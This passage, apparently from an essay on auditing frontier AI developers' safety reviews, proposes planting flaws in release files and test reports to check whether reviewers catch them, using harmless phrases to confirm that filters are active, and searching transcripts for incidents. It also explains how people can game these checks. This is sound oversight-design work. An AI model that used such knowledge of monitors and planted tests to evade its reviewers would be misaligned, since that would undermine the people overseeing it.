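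The company should also examine the three planted flaws that the reviewers missed. If all three were omissions, the reviewers probably judge what is in the file well but don't notice what is missing. The company could give them a list of the tests that a complete file should contain. If the repairs hold and the incidents are minor, releasing the model in stages would be reasonable, although the file would still provide almost no evidence about very rare catastrophes.

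### Burden, leaks and targets

Reviewers may object to the extra work of reading fake files. A panel that makes eight release decisions in two years can't also review 20 invented releases, and would soon guess which were real. Testers can instead plant flaws in smaller items, such as single test reports, which reviewers see far more often. Airports similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage, then tell the screener that the weapons were fake. Testers likewise need to reveal each planted flaw before anyone acts on it. A company that can't afford the whole list should start with the daily safeguard checks and the forecasts, which cost little and take reviewers little time.

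Some of these tests involve dangerous information, but most of the results don't. A company can publish how many attacks succeeded without describing them. A planted flaw can be something harmless, such as a wrong denominator. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file that their products treat as a virus, and AI developers could use harmless phrases in the same way to check that a filter is on. When testers need sensitive access, they can work on the company's premises or on its computers. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to match types of access with their risks and ways to reduce them.

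Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes rules that would let a developer redact confidential or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that redactions will still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A company could partly address this concern by committing in advance to publish certain numbers, such as the share of planted flaws caught, whatever they are.

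People can game any of these tests. If executives' bonuses depend on catching planted flaws, reviewers will learn what planted flaws look like and may neglect everything else. Litvak published all 100 errors, knowing this would ruin them as a test, because other people can apply the method to new papers. Safety testers should likewise replace their planted flaws often and keep the next set secret. Using several tests also makes cheating harder, because a trick that works on one can fail another. A panel that objects to everything will catch every planted flaw but will also reject the sound files, and one that forecasts no incidents will score poorly once outsiders search the transcripts. The tests give little protection if the company controls all of them, so people it can't dismiss for finding something should control at least the planted flaws and the incident search.
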